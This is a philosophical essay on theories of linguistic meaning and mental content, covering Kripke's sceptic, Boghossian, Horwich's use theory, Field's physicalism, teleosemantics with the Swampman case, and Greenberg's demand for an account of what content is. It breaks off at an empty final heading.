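If meaning addition by a word were the same thing as using the word in a certain way, the link between them would be necessary for the same reason that Mark Twain had to be Samuel Clemens, and many philosophers think that identities leave nothing to explain. Boghossian gives two arguments against identifying meaning with dispositions, and he intends both to work even if scientists would have to discover the identity.

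His first argument is about explanation. Suppose Jones looks at "68 + 57" and is disposed to say 125, but keeps quiet. Boghossian thinks Jones was disposed to say it partly *because* he means plus. If meaning plus were the disposition, the disposition would have to help explain itself. Identifying water with H2O doesn't raise this problem, since whatever we can explain by saying that something is water, we can also explain by saying that it is H2O.

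This is close to Katzav's objection to Horwich, and a similar reply is available. The disposition to answer this one question is only part of what a dispositional theorist would identify with meaning plus. Jones might have it because of a more general disposition, such as one to add digits column by column and carry. But the argument does show that the theorist must choose a disposition that nobody would explain by saying that Jones means plus, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

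Boghossian's other argument starts from the fact that people make mistakes. If meaning addition is the same as being disposed to give sums in conditions C, nobody who means addition can get a sum wrong in C. For human beings, C might include being well rested in a quiet room. But Boghossian imagines that Jabba the Hutt, the alien gangster from *Star Wars*, adds best when short of sleep in a noisy place with harsh lighting. Jabba would get sums wrong in C, so on this view he wouldn't mean addition.

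Human adders probably differ in a similar way. One person may learn to add by pushing heaps together and counting them. Another might learn from two equations:

*x* + 0 = *x*

*x* + (the number after *y*) = the number after (*x* + *y*)

A procedure with heaps is basic for the first person, and a readiness to accept two sentences is basic for the second. It seems clear that the two people could mean the same thing. Horwich might look for one regularity behind both uses, but if there isn't one, meaning addition can't be identical to either use.

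A theorist could instead identify meaning addition with something more general that Jabba and both of these people have in common, such as having *some* state that does a certain job. If we knew what the job was, we could explain why pushing heaps together makes one person mean addition, since that procedure does the job in her case. This would be the same sort of explanation as Horgan's account of liquidity. So an identity with one particular pattern of use would excuse a theorist from explaining the link, but it is probably false. An identity with a general property is more plausible, and a theorist who had one could give the explanation that Horgan asks for.

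### Boghossian's case against determinate meaning

Neither of these arguments touches supervenience, as Boghossian points out. Jabba and Jones can mean the same while having different dispositions, so long as nobody with exactly Jones's dispositions could mean something else. But Boghossian thinks that the sceptic's argument from finitude can be made to work against supervenience too. His conclusion is weaker than Kripke's, because it is conditional: *if* naturalistic facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. (By naturalistic facts he means purely physical or functional ones.)

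The argument concerns *quus-like* functions, which resemble Miller's skaddition. They agree with addition up to some number too long for us to take in (an *inaccessible* number) and differ from it after that. Infinitely many such functions exist, and Boghossian claims that nothing naturalistic makes "+" stand for addition rather than one of them.

Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke that finite things can have infinitely many dispositions. A glass is disposed to break if someone hits it in one spot, or slightly to the left, or at a different angle, and so on without end. Boghossian agrees that the glass has all of these dispositions, but says it has them because of what it is already like, whereas Jones would have to change before he could take in an inaccessible number.

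C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested that Jones might be disposed to give the sum even though he never would. A glass is still fragile even if a watching sorcerer would make it unbreakable the instant it fell, or if its packing would keep it from breaking. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird replied that the sorcerer and the packing are outside the glass, and Boghossian added that Jones's limits are part of his own cognitive powers.

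Boghossian accepts Kripke's point that nobody knows what Jones would say with a larger brain and a longer life. But he argues that there may be conditions in which Jones would always give the sum, and that scientists could discover these conditions and describe them without mentioning meaning. Our ignorance means that we can't yet assert a theory that depends on such conditions, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

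The case against supervenience therefore depends on Jones's current dispositions. None of these favours one answer over another for inaccessible numbers, and Boghossian asks how they could then make one answer *correct*. Like Kripke's version of the argument, this is a problem only for a theory that requires each correct answer to match one that Jones would give, and supervenience doesn't require this.

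Jones also has dispositions that concern every number at once. For example, he may be disposed to accept that, for all numbers, if *x* + *z* = *y* + *z*, then *x* = *y*. Addition obeys this law. A quus-like function that gives 5 for all inaccessible numbers does not, since it gives 5 for many different values of *x*. Boghossian would reply that the law excludes the function only if "every number" and "=" already have determinate meanings, and he says that his argument applies to every word that can't be defined in other words. On his view, each word needs its own support from the base facts. A theorist who thinks the words could get their meanings together will want to know why he rules that out.

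### Regularity, interpretation and quadders

Henry Jackman takes this last approach in one of the essays that Verheggen introduces. He thinks Kripke's mistake was to tie the meaning of each word only to the speaker's dispositions to use that word. On his view, a person's words mean whatever they would mean on the best interpretation of everything she says and does. If Jones forgets to carry but accepts correction when he counts out coins, an interpreter might conclude that he means addition and makes mistakes. Jackman believes this approach also deals with the problem that our dispositions are finite.

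James Shaw, in the same collection, offers something closer to a rule. On his view, Jones meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the core, good applications of "+" that he and other calculators have made. Shaw thinks this regularity is part of what *makes* it true that Jones meant addition, whereas Kripke had dismissed simplicity as only a guide to choosing between hypotheses. Shaw thinks regularity matters because it affects when we are willing to say that people mean something. The link between use and meaning would then depend partly on how we use the word "meaning", which would make it less mysterious.

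Shaw considers the reply that what seems to be regularity might instead be *schregularity*. As Tana reports, he answers that this doubt could apply only to how people used words like "regular" in the past, not to how they use them now. Tana objects that picking out one continuation as the most regular already involves interpreting past use, and that the sceptic can always produce another interpretation. But this objection concerns how people judge regularity, and if addition is a more regular continuation than a quus-like function, it was so before anyone judged it to be. A harder problem for Shaw is that he states his rule in terms of *good* applications. If those are the ones that fit what Jones meant, Shaw is assuming the fact that the rule was supposed to explain.

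Anandi Hattiangadi denies that there is any necessary link to explain. As Verheggen reports, Hattiangadi defends "semantic dualism", the view that facts about meaning are additional to the physical facts. She considers worlds that are physically identical to ours and contain nothing beyond what that requires. If meaning supervenes on the physical, everyone in such a world means what we mean. Hattiangadi argues that in one such possible world people mean quaddition by "+" (she calls them quadders), and in another they are "zombies", whose words and thoughts have no content. If either world is possible, the first step of Soames's argument is false when the base facts are physical.

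Soames could reply that people can also describe a glass of H2O that isn't water, though there couldn't be one. But that description seems coherent only while we leave out the rest of the world. If we add that H2O fills the lakes, falls as rain, quenches thirst and is what everyone calls "water", the claim that there is no water becomes very hard to understand. The description of quadders already includes all the physical detail, so we can't make it harder to understand by adding some. In this respect water is a poor precedent for a link between use and meaning that nobody could derive.

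It is less clear that quadders are possible. A quadder would give all the answers we give, teach children as we do, and insist that by "+" she means addition. The only difference is that she is said to mean something else, and a use theorist will say that this contradicts the rest of the description. If nothing physical fixes what people mean, Hattiangadi also needs some account of how it is connected with what they say. She could say that a law of nature connects them, and physicists already accept that some laws have no further explanation. But a law that holds only in some possible worlds wouldn't give Horwich or Soames the necessary link they believe in.

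## Theories that treat content as something to be discovered, like a chemical kind

Hattiangadi can allow that only a law of nature connects what people mean with what they say. A materialist needs more than that, and Hartry Field used an example from chemistry to explain what more is needed. In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, Field (1972) defends physicalism, the view that physical facts can in principle explain all the facts of chemistry, biology, psychology and meaning. He treats it as a very general empirical hypothesis. Physicists once hoped to explain everything mechanically, and they gave up only after repeatedly failing to explain electromagnetism that way. Field thinks that if some facts about meaning have no physical explanation, people will find this out in the same way.

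Field's example from biology is a woman with two sons, only one of whom has haemophilia. Geneticists say that one egg contained a gene for haemophilia and the other didn't. Field thinks biologists shouldn't settle for saying that an egg "has the gene", because some physical difference between the eggs must explain why only one son is ill. A physicalist can also reject a notion altogether, as Field would reject the idea that someone now living has the same soul as someone long dead, but he wants to keep reference and explain it physically, as with the gene.

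### Two lists

An element's *valence* is a number that represents how it combines with other elements. Nineteenth-century chemists used valences to predict compounds long before anyone knew what gave an element its valence. One of them could have offered this definition:

*E* has valence *n* if and only if *E* is potassium and *n* is +1, or *E* is sodium and *n* is +1, or *E* is sulphur and *n* is −2, or ...

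with a clause for every element. Field grants that such a list would be correct, but denies that it would reduce valence to anything. The reduction came in the early twentieth century, when scientists explained valence by the structure of atoms. A potassium atom has one electron outside its filled shells and gives it up easily. A sulphur atom is two electrons short of a filled shell. One sulphur atom can therefore take electrons from two potassium atoms, and the compound is K2S. Sodium has the same valence as potassium because it too has one electron to spare, whereas the list makes this look like a coincidence. If nobody had ever found such an account, Field says, scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism.

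His target is the logician Alfred Tarski, who in the 1930s defined truth for certain formal languages. Tarski showed how the truth of a sentence depends on what its names stand for and what its predicates apply to, and Field thinks this was extremely important. But for the names themselves, Tarski's method yields only another list. For German it would begin:

*N* denotes *a* if and only if *N* is "Frankreich" and *a* is France, or *N* is "Deutschland" and *a* is Germany, or ...

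This list is correct too, and it doesn't use any word like "refers" on the right-hand side. But someone could learn the whole list without finding out what German speakers do, or what happened to them, that connects "Deutschland" with Germany. The list doesn't cover names introduced later, and we can't use it to work out what "Deutschland" would have denoted if people had used it differently. English needs a separate list, so the two lists don't explain what "France" and "Frankreich" have in common. Field adds that a list like this could make witchcraft compatible with physicalism, because someone could define "casts a spell on" by listing every witch with her victims, as long as witches cast only finitely many spells.

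### Whether a use theory is a list

Horwich's use theory also gives each word a separate entry, with no general rule connecting the entries, so it seems similar to the valence list.

Unlike the clauses of Field's lists, however, the inferences that Horwich associates with "and" are supposed to explain how people use the word, just as potassium's spare electron explains how potassium combines with other elements. Potassium's valence of +1 does not explain this. In this respect Horwich's theory is more like an account of each element's structure than a list of valences.

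Horwich's theory has no equivalent of the chemist's step from structure to valence. Chemists can use an element's outer electrons to work out roughly how it will combine, even if nobody has made any of it yet. Suppose that linguists found the basic use property of a foreign word with no English equivalent. On Horwich's theory, they would know what constitutes the word's meaning, but they would have no way to work out what it means. They could say that it means the same as an English word with the same use, but by hypothesis there is none. Field points out a similar limit on lists of denotations, which work only if our own language can denote everything that the foreign names denote.

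Horwich, as a deflationist, would accept a mere list for reference. Field's comparison assumes that reference has an explanatory role, as valence did for chemists who wanted to predict compounds. Someone who doubts this will not mind that the list of names is not a reduction, and will ask for a reduction only of meaning.

### Content as biological function

Field hoped that Kripke's causal chains would supply part of the missing account of reference. In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and David Papineau looked to biology instead. Their approach, *teleosemantics*, identifies the content of a mental state with facts about biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories try to explain why a certain thought is about blossoms forming, and not about the sun shining or about nothing at all. Teleosemanticists accept this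 as their task, and it is very close to the explanation condition that Horwich rejects.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. In general, a trait has the function of producing an effect if past selection favoured the trait because it produced that effect. A trait can have a function that it rarely fulfils. The function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, though almost none do.

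Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, gives a rule that takes us from functions to contents. It applies wherever one system, the producer, generates a state *R*, and another, the consumer, responds to *R* with some behaviour *B*. Then:

*R* has the content *C* if and only if *C* is the condition under which *B* will fulfil the consumer's function.

The producer and consumer can be parts of one animal or two different animals. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and leopards, and the monkeys that hear them take different precautions. Running up a tree helps against a leopard, so the call that makes monkeys do this means that there is a leopard about. The same rule covers all three calls, and would cover a fourth that nobody had yet recorded. A list of calls and their meanings can't cover unrecorded cases, and on Horwich's view no theory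 of the meanings of words can either.

People can ascribe beliefs without knowing about natural selection, so a theory that explains belief in terms of natural selection would be hopeless as an analysis of the ordinary concept. Its defenders offer it as a discovery about what beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such theories are usually intended as *real nature* theories. On this view, people can recognise beliefs without knowing what a belief is, just as they can recognise water without knowing what water is.

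### The frog

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, the frog's eye sends a signal to the optic tectum, a part of the brain, and signals from there make the tongue shoot out in the right direction. The tectum's signal is the state *R*, the snap is the behaviour *B*, and the tongue-snapping system is the consumer. Papineau takes this system's function to be catching insects, because that is how it benefited earlier frogs. A snap to the left catches an insect only if there is an insect on the left, so by the rule, the signal that produces this snap means that there is an insect on the left.

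A frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The signal is the same, but there is no insect, so what it represents is false, even if pellets set off the signal every time. On a dispositional theory, the signal would seem to mean *fly or pellet*, just as "horse" seemed to mean *horse or cow*. Teleosemanticists can say that the frog is making a mistake, because snapping at pellets never helped its ancestors.

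The rule gives a definite answer only if the consumer has a definite function, and the frog's history allows several descriptions of that function. Its ancestors' snaps caught flies, which were both food and small dark moving things. "Fly", "food" and "small dark thing" would each give the signal a different content, as less common targets show.

| What passes the frog | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark thing" |
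|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | True | True | True |
| A lead pellet | False | False | True |
| A scrap of meat on a thread | False | True | True |
| A fly that frogs can't digest | True | False | True |

There are reasons for each candidate. Millikan favours food, since catching flies helped frogs only because flies are nourishing. Papineau notes that the parts of biological systems have more specific functions. When a frog catches an indigestible fly, its tongue has arguably done its job and its stomach has failed. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, prefers the small dark thing, because the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and scientists mention these features when they explain how it works. A drawback of her view is that a frog snapping at a pellet isn't misrepresenting anything. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes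 such indeterminacy as the main objection to the approach.

The frogs' past meals fit all three contents (*fly*, *food* and *small dark thing*), just as Jones's past sums fit both addition and quus. A history of selection includes both what the frogs ate and why eating it helped them. The second fact counts against *small dark thing* as a description of what the snapping was for, but it doesn't settle whether the snapping was for flies or for food.

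Perhaps the frog's signal has no content as precise as an English word, which seems tolerable for frogs. A person has separate states for flies and food and uses them in different plans, so the states can have different functions. Numbers are harder, because none of our ancestors gained anything from following addition instead of a quus-like function. Teleosemanticists can say that new states get their functions from older mechanisms, such as those for learning, whose function is to produce useful states. They would still have to show that these mechanisms favour addition over the quus-like function.

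### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and the molecules there forming, by coincidence, an exact duplicate of a living person. This duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets the original's friends and talks about the weather. But he has no ancestors, and natural selection did not favour any part of him for anything. None of his states has a function, so on a teleosemantic theory none of them has any content, and he has no beliefs.

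Most people find this very hard to accept. Papineau sees some reason to doubt that his own duplicate could think about his wife, since it would never have had contact with her. But it seems odd to deny that the duplicate could represent the wetness of the water and the appeal of a dry bank.

Papineau used to reply that a good theory can overrule a few intuitions. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed Papineau's mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau first thought of answering that they might be conscious even without beliefs. But most people think pigs are conscious and eat them anyway. If killing people is worse, this is partly because they make plans and form relationships, which requires representing things.

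### The role that picks out content

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (the Jackson who, with Chalmers, argued that the facts about water are derivable from physics) examined the comparison with water in 1997. According to Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), they held that even "water" comes with a role that people know in advance, that of a colourless, odourless, drinkable liquid, and that chemists discovered that H2O fills it. If content is like water, defenders of the comparison have to say what role people already associate with, for instance, the belief that it is raining, and then show that states with the right biological function fill that role. The role might be that rain tends to produce the belief, and that people who have the belief and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas.

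Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson then argue that people care about the role and not about the function. They imagine surgeons who replace damaged parts of the brain with silicon implants, restoring patients' ability to form certain beliefs. One night a duplicate of an implant forms by chance out of stray molecules, and a surgeon uses it by mistake, but it works perfectly. If having a belief just is having a state with a certain history, the patient seems to have grounds for complaint. Yet it would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant has the wrong history.

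In 2001 Papineau accepted the model and argued that it answers both cases. Someone dying of thirst would drink from a pool of XYZ, the equally drinkable liquid in Putnam's story, even though it isn't H2O, and nobody thinks that this refutes chemistry. Chemists claim that H2O fills the role of water in the actual world, and teleosemanticists likewise claim that states with a history of selection fill the role of beliefs in the actual world. What might fill these roles elsewhere has no bearing on either claim. Our concern for Swampman and for the patient depends on the role, which their states still fill.

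Papineau says that if the actual world contained plenty of swamp people, states with a history of selection wouldn't be what fills the role, and the theory would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, denies that teleosemanticists can dismiss the objection as fiction, and argues that the actual world has contained plenty of creatures like Swampman in the relevant respect. Less exotic cases also put some pressure on the theory. For example, the first animal with a useful mutation has a trait that selection could not yet have favoured.

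Papineau's defence also makes the theory much weaker. He left open whether "belief" refers in every possible world to what fills the belief role in ours, as "water" does on Kripke's account, or refers in each world to whatever fills the role there. On the second reading Swampman has beliefs, so a history of selection is something that all actual beliefs have, but it isn't what having a belief consists in. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in *A Pyrrhic Victory for Teleonomy* (2002) that the theory had become hard to distinguish from their own. They define beliefs by their role, and they can agree that the states that fill it happen to have evolved.

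### Whether history explains what beliefs do

In a 2020 objection that Papineau discusses, Peter Schulte asked whether functions play the role for content that H2O plays for water. People had to discover that water is the liquid that covers 71% of the earth, but nobody would say that being water consists in that. H2O is different because it explains how water behaves. For functions to play the same role, a history of selection would have to explain how beliefs behave. Schulte thinks it can't, because what a state does now depends on what it is like now. Swampman has no history of selection, but his states would make him take an umbrella just as reliably as ours do.

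In 2001 Papineau had already admitted that a history of selection doesn't cause anything to happen in the way that molecular structure does, but he suggested that it can still be informative. If you learn that a machine someone uses as a spinning wheel was designed as a bicycle, you can understand various quirks that make it spin badly. This is a good reason to study the history of the mind, but it doesn't show that beliefs consist in their history. As Papineau says, someone who knew exactly how the machine worked would learn nothing more about its powers from its past.

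Papineau's more ambitious 2022 answer is that the nature of a kind has to explain why the features by which we recognise the kind go together across all its members, but needn't explain why each member has them. Water's molecular structure does this. Copies of *Moby-Dick* share thousands of words because they all derive from one original. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks. They each evolved these features to catch insects in flight, rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor. Papineau says that such shared pressures are the nature of the kind *aerial insectivore*.

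He thinks representation is a kind of this last sort. Systems that represent things have a good deal in common:

- Their states stand in for outside conditions and guide behaviour that suits those conditions.
- They have a range of related states for a range of related conditions, as the frog has a signal for each direction.
- They can detect the same condition in many different ways. A monkey can recognise a leopard from behind, or in bad light.
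- They build complicated representations out of simpler ones, such as shapes out of edges.
- They improve through learning.

Eyes alone have evolved separately dozens of times, so common descent doesn't explain the resemblance. Papineau explains it by selection, which repeatedly favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances. He therefore identifies representing with having a state that selection has favoured for this purpose, and he now says outright that Swampman wouldn't represent anything.

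This meets Schulte's demand for an explanation, but it is doubtful that what explains why a kind's features go together is always what makes something a member of that kind. If lightning produced a duplicate of a bat, and the duplicate spent the night catching moths, it would surely be an aerial insectivore, an animal that eats insects while flying. Evolution explains why there are so many aerial insectivores and why they are so alike, but it isn't what makes each of them an aerial insectivore. A critic can say the same about representation, and Swampman would have all five features on Papineau's list.

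Representational systems also have the five features whatever their states are about, so the features' common origin doesn't explain why the frog's signal is about insects and the monkey's call is about leopards. The rule about consumers explains that, but theories that don't appeal to history can use a similar rule. One of them, *success semantics*, says that a belief is true exactly when the actions it prompts would satisfy the person's desires. When Swampman wants to be dry and a certain state makes him climb onto the bank, that state is true if the bank is dry. Papineau concedes that theories like this seem to explain present behaviour and its success just as well as his own does. His theory differs by adding a claim about why representation is a natural kind.

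## Whether the nature of meaning should explain what fixes it

Papineau works out the content of a signal from what the signal is for, and Horwich finds the meaning of a word in whatever regularity explains the rest of its use. Someone could accept either proposal and still wonder what content *is*, if a biological function or a regularity in use can supply it. Mark Greenberg (2014), in *Troubles for Content II*, argues that theorists should try to answer this question. He thinks a philosopher could correctly list all the facts that fix content without having said what it is for something to have content. Until we know what it is, he thinks, we can't properly explain why those facts fix it.

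Philosophers who demand an explanation from theorists of meaning usually have to say why they don't demand one from chemists. Greenberg doesn't have to, because he thinks chemists have already given one.

### What makes something water and what water is

A glass of water has a complete subatomic description, D, which gives the position of every electron and proton in the water, together with the laws of physics. The stuff in the glass is water in virtue of fitting D. But to be water is to be H2O, not to fit D. Hardly any water fits D, because the electrons and protons in other samples are in different places. Similarly, an act can be wrong in virtue of being the torture of a cat for fun, but that isn't what it is to be wrong, since most wrong acts don't involve cats.

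Collecting more examples of what gives things a property doesn't explain what the property is. A list of every subatomic description that would make something water would cover all possible samples of water and nothing else, but being water isn't the same as matching a description on that endless list. Moral philosophers can name plenty of things that make acts wrong, yet they still disagree about what wrongness is.

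The distinction is easy to overlook because "this is water because it is H2O" happens to mention the nature of water. "This is water because it fits D" has the same form and is also true, but it leaves out what water is. So a theorist who shows that a word means *dog* because people use it in a certain way may have found what it is to mean *dog*, or only the counterpart of D.

### Regicide and the argument by cases

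Greenberg claims that when certain facts make something an F, they do so partly because of what it is to be an F. His example is regicide. Two stabbings could be alike in every movement and wound, and yet only one of them be a regicide, because of who the victims were. A theorist could show this with thought experiments that vary only the social facts, much as Putnam varied the liquid in the lakes, and she could call her discovery "externalism about regicide". She would be right, but she would not have explained why regicide depends on social facts. The explanation is that a regicide is the killing of a king, and being a king is a matter of how a person stands to other people. Philosophers have shown that the contents of people's thoughts depend on their surroundings and their community. Greenberg thinks this is valuable, but that it leaves them in much the same position as the theorist of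 regicide.

He also has a general argument. Suppose that to be F is to be G, and that something is F in virtue of being P, where being P is different from being G. In the case of the glass, to be F is to be water, to be G is to be H2O, and to be P is to fit D. Since the thing is F, it is also G. How is its being P related to its being G?

- If neither depends on the other, then being P makes the thing F in a way that has nothing to do with its being G. But then to be F can't be to be G.
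- If the thing is P because it is G, then its being P can't be what makes it F. For example, the stuff in the glass boils at 100 °C because it is H2O, so boiling at 100 °C isn't what makes it water.
- If the thing is G because it is P, then being P makes it F by making it G.

Only the last option fits the assumptions. If it holds, part of why being P makes the thing F is that to be F is to be G. For example, D is enough for water because D makes the stuff H2O, and to be water is to be H2O.

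Greenberg finds it bizarre to suggest that a thing's being G depends in some way on its being P, but that being P doesn't *make* it G. Being P would then make the thing F without making it G, even though being F is nothing more than being G.

The argument assumes that we can give a complete account, in more basic terms, of what it is to be F. Greenberg thinks a partial account can also help. Perhaps nobody can give a full account of knowledge, but part of what it is to know something is that it is true. This explains why the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris is part of what makes it the case that someone knows it is there.

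### How water meets the demand

Greenberg wants a statement of what water is because that statement explains why subatomic facts are enough for there to be water in the glass. He isn't asking why water is H2O, so Block and Stalnaker can still say that identities don't have explanations. Someone who says that water is H2O, and that there is no more to say, has given Greenberg everything he asks for.

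Horwich rejects the reading-off condition and the explanation condition together, but the case of water shows that they are different. Nobody could have worked out the nature of water just by thinking about it, yet that nature explains why D is enough. For this reason, Greenberg thinks that Soames's reply to Kripke's sceptic doesn't affect his own demand. Soames thinks base facts may necessitate a meaning that nobody can infer from them, but Greenberg points out that Soames doesn't consider whether the nature of meaning could explain the necessity. It could do so even if people had to discover that nature by investigation or could describe it only in part.

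An explanation of this sort might not make anyone less puzzled. The American Philosophical Association blog's *comment on grounding physicalism and the explanatory gap* (2018) raises the question of whether appealing to something's nature can make its grounds *intelligible*, with pain as one of its cases. If being in pain were the same as having one's C-fibres fire, subatomic facts would be enough for pain because they would be enough for the firing. This explanation has the same form as the one for water, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone puzzled about pain. Schaffer thinks the explanations of water and consciousness are equally transparent and differ only in the principles they need. A correct account of what content is might likewise explain why use fixes it and still leave people feeling that something was missing.

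### Natural properties

David Lewis answered Kripke's sceptic by adding something to use. Some properties are more *natural* than others, in that the things that share them are objectively alike. Electrons resemble one another, whereas the things that are either electrons or teaspoons are a mixed bag. Lewis proposed that words tend to stand for natural properties, so that if a person's use of a word fits two candidates equally well, it stands for the more natural one. Addition is more natural than quus, so Jones meant addition. (Shaw's appeal to regularity is a close relative of this idea.)

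Lewis argues that use alone would leave meaning radically indeterminate, so something else must help to fix it, and that naturalness would do so. Greenberg does not object to this form of argument, and he too thinks that the structure of the world helps to fix content. But he wants an account of what having content is that explains why the naturalness of a property helps to make it part of what someone is thinking.

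Naturalness must have some advantage besides giving a definite answer about what Jones meant. Alphabetical order would also give one, since "addition" comes before "quaddition", but nobody would take that proposal seriously. An account of what content is might explain the advantage. For instance, if having a concept is partly a matter of trying to sort things as they really are, it makes sense that real similarities, rather than the alphabet, should help fix which concept a person has.

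### Why every word should get its meaning in the same way

Horwich denies that meaning in general has a nature. On his view, the nature of meaning *dog* is one basic use property, and the nature of meaning *electron* is another. Each claim could explain something, as "water is H2O" does. But the claims all have the same form, since every word has its meaning in virtue of whichever property explains the rest of its use. Greenberg thinks this uniformity needs an explanation, and that the natural place to look for one is the nature of meaning in general.

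He supports this with Kit Fine's idea that necessary truths have their source in the natures of things. Suppose it is necessary that if people use a mental symbol in a certain way, it means *dog* in virtue of that use, and that the same goes for *electron* and every other content. If each of these truths came from the nature of a different concept, countless truths of the same form would have unrelated explanations. They don't seem to come from the nature of the dispositions to use symbols, because a scientist could know exactly what it is to have such a disposition without knowing that it gives the symbol a content. Nor do they come from what "in virtue of" means, since people can understand that without knowing anything about content. Greenberg concludes that they come at least partly from what it is to have content.

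Horwich could reply by citing the rule behind his comparison with water, which is that whatever explains the characteristic effects of a phenomenon constitutes it. If that rule is correct, it is no coincidence that every word's meaning follows it, because water follows it too. This seems a good answer to the point about uniformity, provided every word a person uses gets its meaning this way.

### Deference

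Not every word does. Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is painful and that older people often get it. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

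Burge thinks the man came in with a false belief about *arthritis*, the same disease the doctor was talking about. This seems right, since otherwise the doctor wouldn't have been correcting him. But the regularity that explained the man's use of the word covered thighs as well as joints. He meant *arthritis* anyway, because he deferred to doctors about what the word applies to.

Horwich allows for cases like this. He says a person can mean what others mean by a word without following the relevant regularity exactly, so long as the person roughly follows it and "is disposed to defer to the experts." Greenberg finds Horwich's discussion brief and not entirely clear, but he takes it to imply that there are two ways to mean something by a word. The doctor means *arthritis* because of the property that explains her own use of the word, while the patient means it because of the property that explains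 the doctor's use. If so, meaning *arthritis* doesn't reduce to having a certain basic use property. Horwich's rule about characteristic effects doesn't cover the patient either, because what explains his use is not what gives his word its meaning.

Horwich might say that his theory is about what "arthritis" means in English, and that the patient means the same thing because he speaks English. The rule would then apply to the whole community's use of the word. But this leaves open what it is for an individual to mean *arthritis*, and why the doctor and the patient both count as meaning it.

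In an earlier paper, *Incomplete understanding, deference, and the content of thought* (2007), Greenberg complains that philosophers use deference to avoid changing their theories. They keep the same account of what it is to have a concept and add that some people have one by "piggybacking" on others. He thinks taking such cases seriously forces us to rethink what content is.

One reason is that deference also causes trouble for the account of people who *don't* defer. A second man might use "arthritis" just as the patient did before his appointment, but refuse to accept correction. If a doctor objects, he says that he uses the word for this sort of pain wherever it occurs. He seems to have a different concept, which we could call *tharthritis*, and his belief about his thigh may well be true. Both men used the word in the way that fits *tharthritis*, but only the second man meant *tharthritis*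 by it. So using a word in the way that fits a concept is not enough for having that concept; the person must also not be deferring to people who use the word differently. If deferring to a doctor and using a word the right way without deferring are both ways of having a concept, a theory of content should explain what they have in common.

### Jade, blue and obligation

Greenberg sees at least three possibilities.

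Content might be like jade, which is two different minerals. The doctor and the patient would then both have thoughts about arthritis, but not because of anything they had in common. Greenberg thinks this would be a major and disappointing discovery, because the theory of content would have no single subject. Arguably, it would also mean that people who only half understand a concept don't have thoughts with content in the same sense as everyone else.

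Alternatively, content might be like a shade of blue. Two paints can look the same in daylight even though they reflect different mixtures of wavelengths, because the eye has only three types of colour receptor and both mixtures affect them in the same way. If being that shade consists in how a surface affects people, a single account explains why both paints have it.

Or content might be like obligation. One person has an obligation because she swore an oath, and another because he knowingly joined a practice and took its benefits. People understand obligation well enough to see why an oath can create one, even if nobody can say completely what an obligation is.

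A theory that combines use with a clause about deference could be true in any of these cases, so Greenberg calls such theories "seriously underdeveloped". To show what a unified account might look like, he sketches the *responsibility view*, on which having a concept is being subject to the standards that distinguish it from other concepts. The patient is subject to doctors' standards for "arthritis" because he defers to them. The man who refuses correction has, in effect, made his own competence the standard. The view also explains why people can use a word with its public meaning while knowing little about it. A beginner who sits down to play chess is bound by the castling rules before he has heard of them, and it may be just as easy to become subject to the standards of a language.

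Greenberg thinks the responsibility view could explain other facts about meaning too. Lewis thought that the structure of the world matters to meaning, and it might matter because it is a source of standards. Kripke thought that a name's reference depends on a chain of speakers leading back to a baptism, but he didn't say what it is about the nature of reference that makes the chain matter. On the responsibility view, the chain matters because a speaker who intends to use the name as others did becomes subject to the standard they followed. Greenberg suggests that Millikan's teleosemantics could be a version of the view, with standards that come from evolutionary history.

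The view is less helpful with Jones. If he is subject to the standards for addition, then 125 is the right answer, but the sceptic will ask why he isn't subject to the standards for quus. Saying that Jones defers to other people doesn't help if their use fits both functions. Greenberg doesn't claim to have solved this problem. He leaves open whether facts about standards reduce to anything more basic, and he isn't optimistic about a complete reduction of content.

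His demand is therefore weaker than Horgan's, which only an explanation in materialist terms can meet. The responsibility view could explain why deference matters, but its explanation relies on standards, and Horgan would ask where those come from. The explanation of water as H2O meets both demands, because chemists can say what H2O is without mentioning anything a materialist would find suspicious.

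### Whether the uniformity belongs to our practice

A follower of Horwich could say that the doctor and the patient are alike in how other people treat them. People want to learn things from what others say, and to correct them when they are wrong. They can do both reasonably well with anyone who would accept a doctor's correction, so we say that the doctor and the patient both mean *arthritis*. Greenberg would then be trying to explain a fact about how people use the verb "mean", which a use theory can try to explain.

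Greenberg leaves a little room for this reply. He mentions a possible exception to his principle for cases in which one set of facts settles another because of a rule about how people talk. Dasgupta leaves more room, arguing that philosophers can explain things with the constitutive sense of "because" even if which explanations are correct depends on people's interests. Two cultures might then give conflicting explanations, each correct relative to its own interests. Dasgupta claims only that this view is open to people who talk about grounding, not that it is true. If it is true of meaning, use may explain meaning partly because people with our interests find it helpful to explain meaning that way.

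But the practice could be meant to explain why people mean *arthritis*, or only why we *say* they do. On the first reading, people mean *arthritis* because it is appropriate, given our practice, to treat them as meaning it. That is an account of what meaning is. Like the account of blue, it appeals to human responses, and it would meet Greenberg's demand instead of rejecting it. On the second reading, we still don't know what makes it true that the doctor and the patient both mean *arthritis*. Horwich can answer that the doctor's use makes it true of the doctor, the patient's deference makes it true of the patient, and there is no more to it. But meaning would then be like jade, and this would weaken his comparison with water, since the stuff in the lake and the stuff in the tap are both water for the same reason, namely that they are H2O.

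### Whether the explanation can stop at natures

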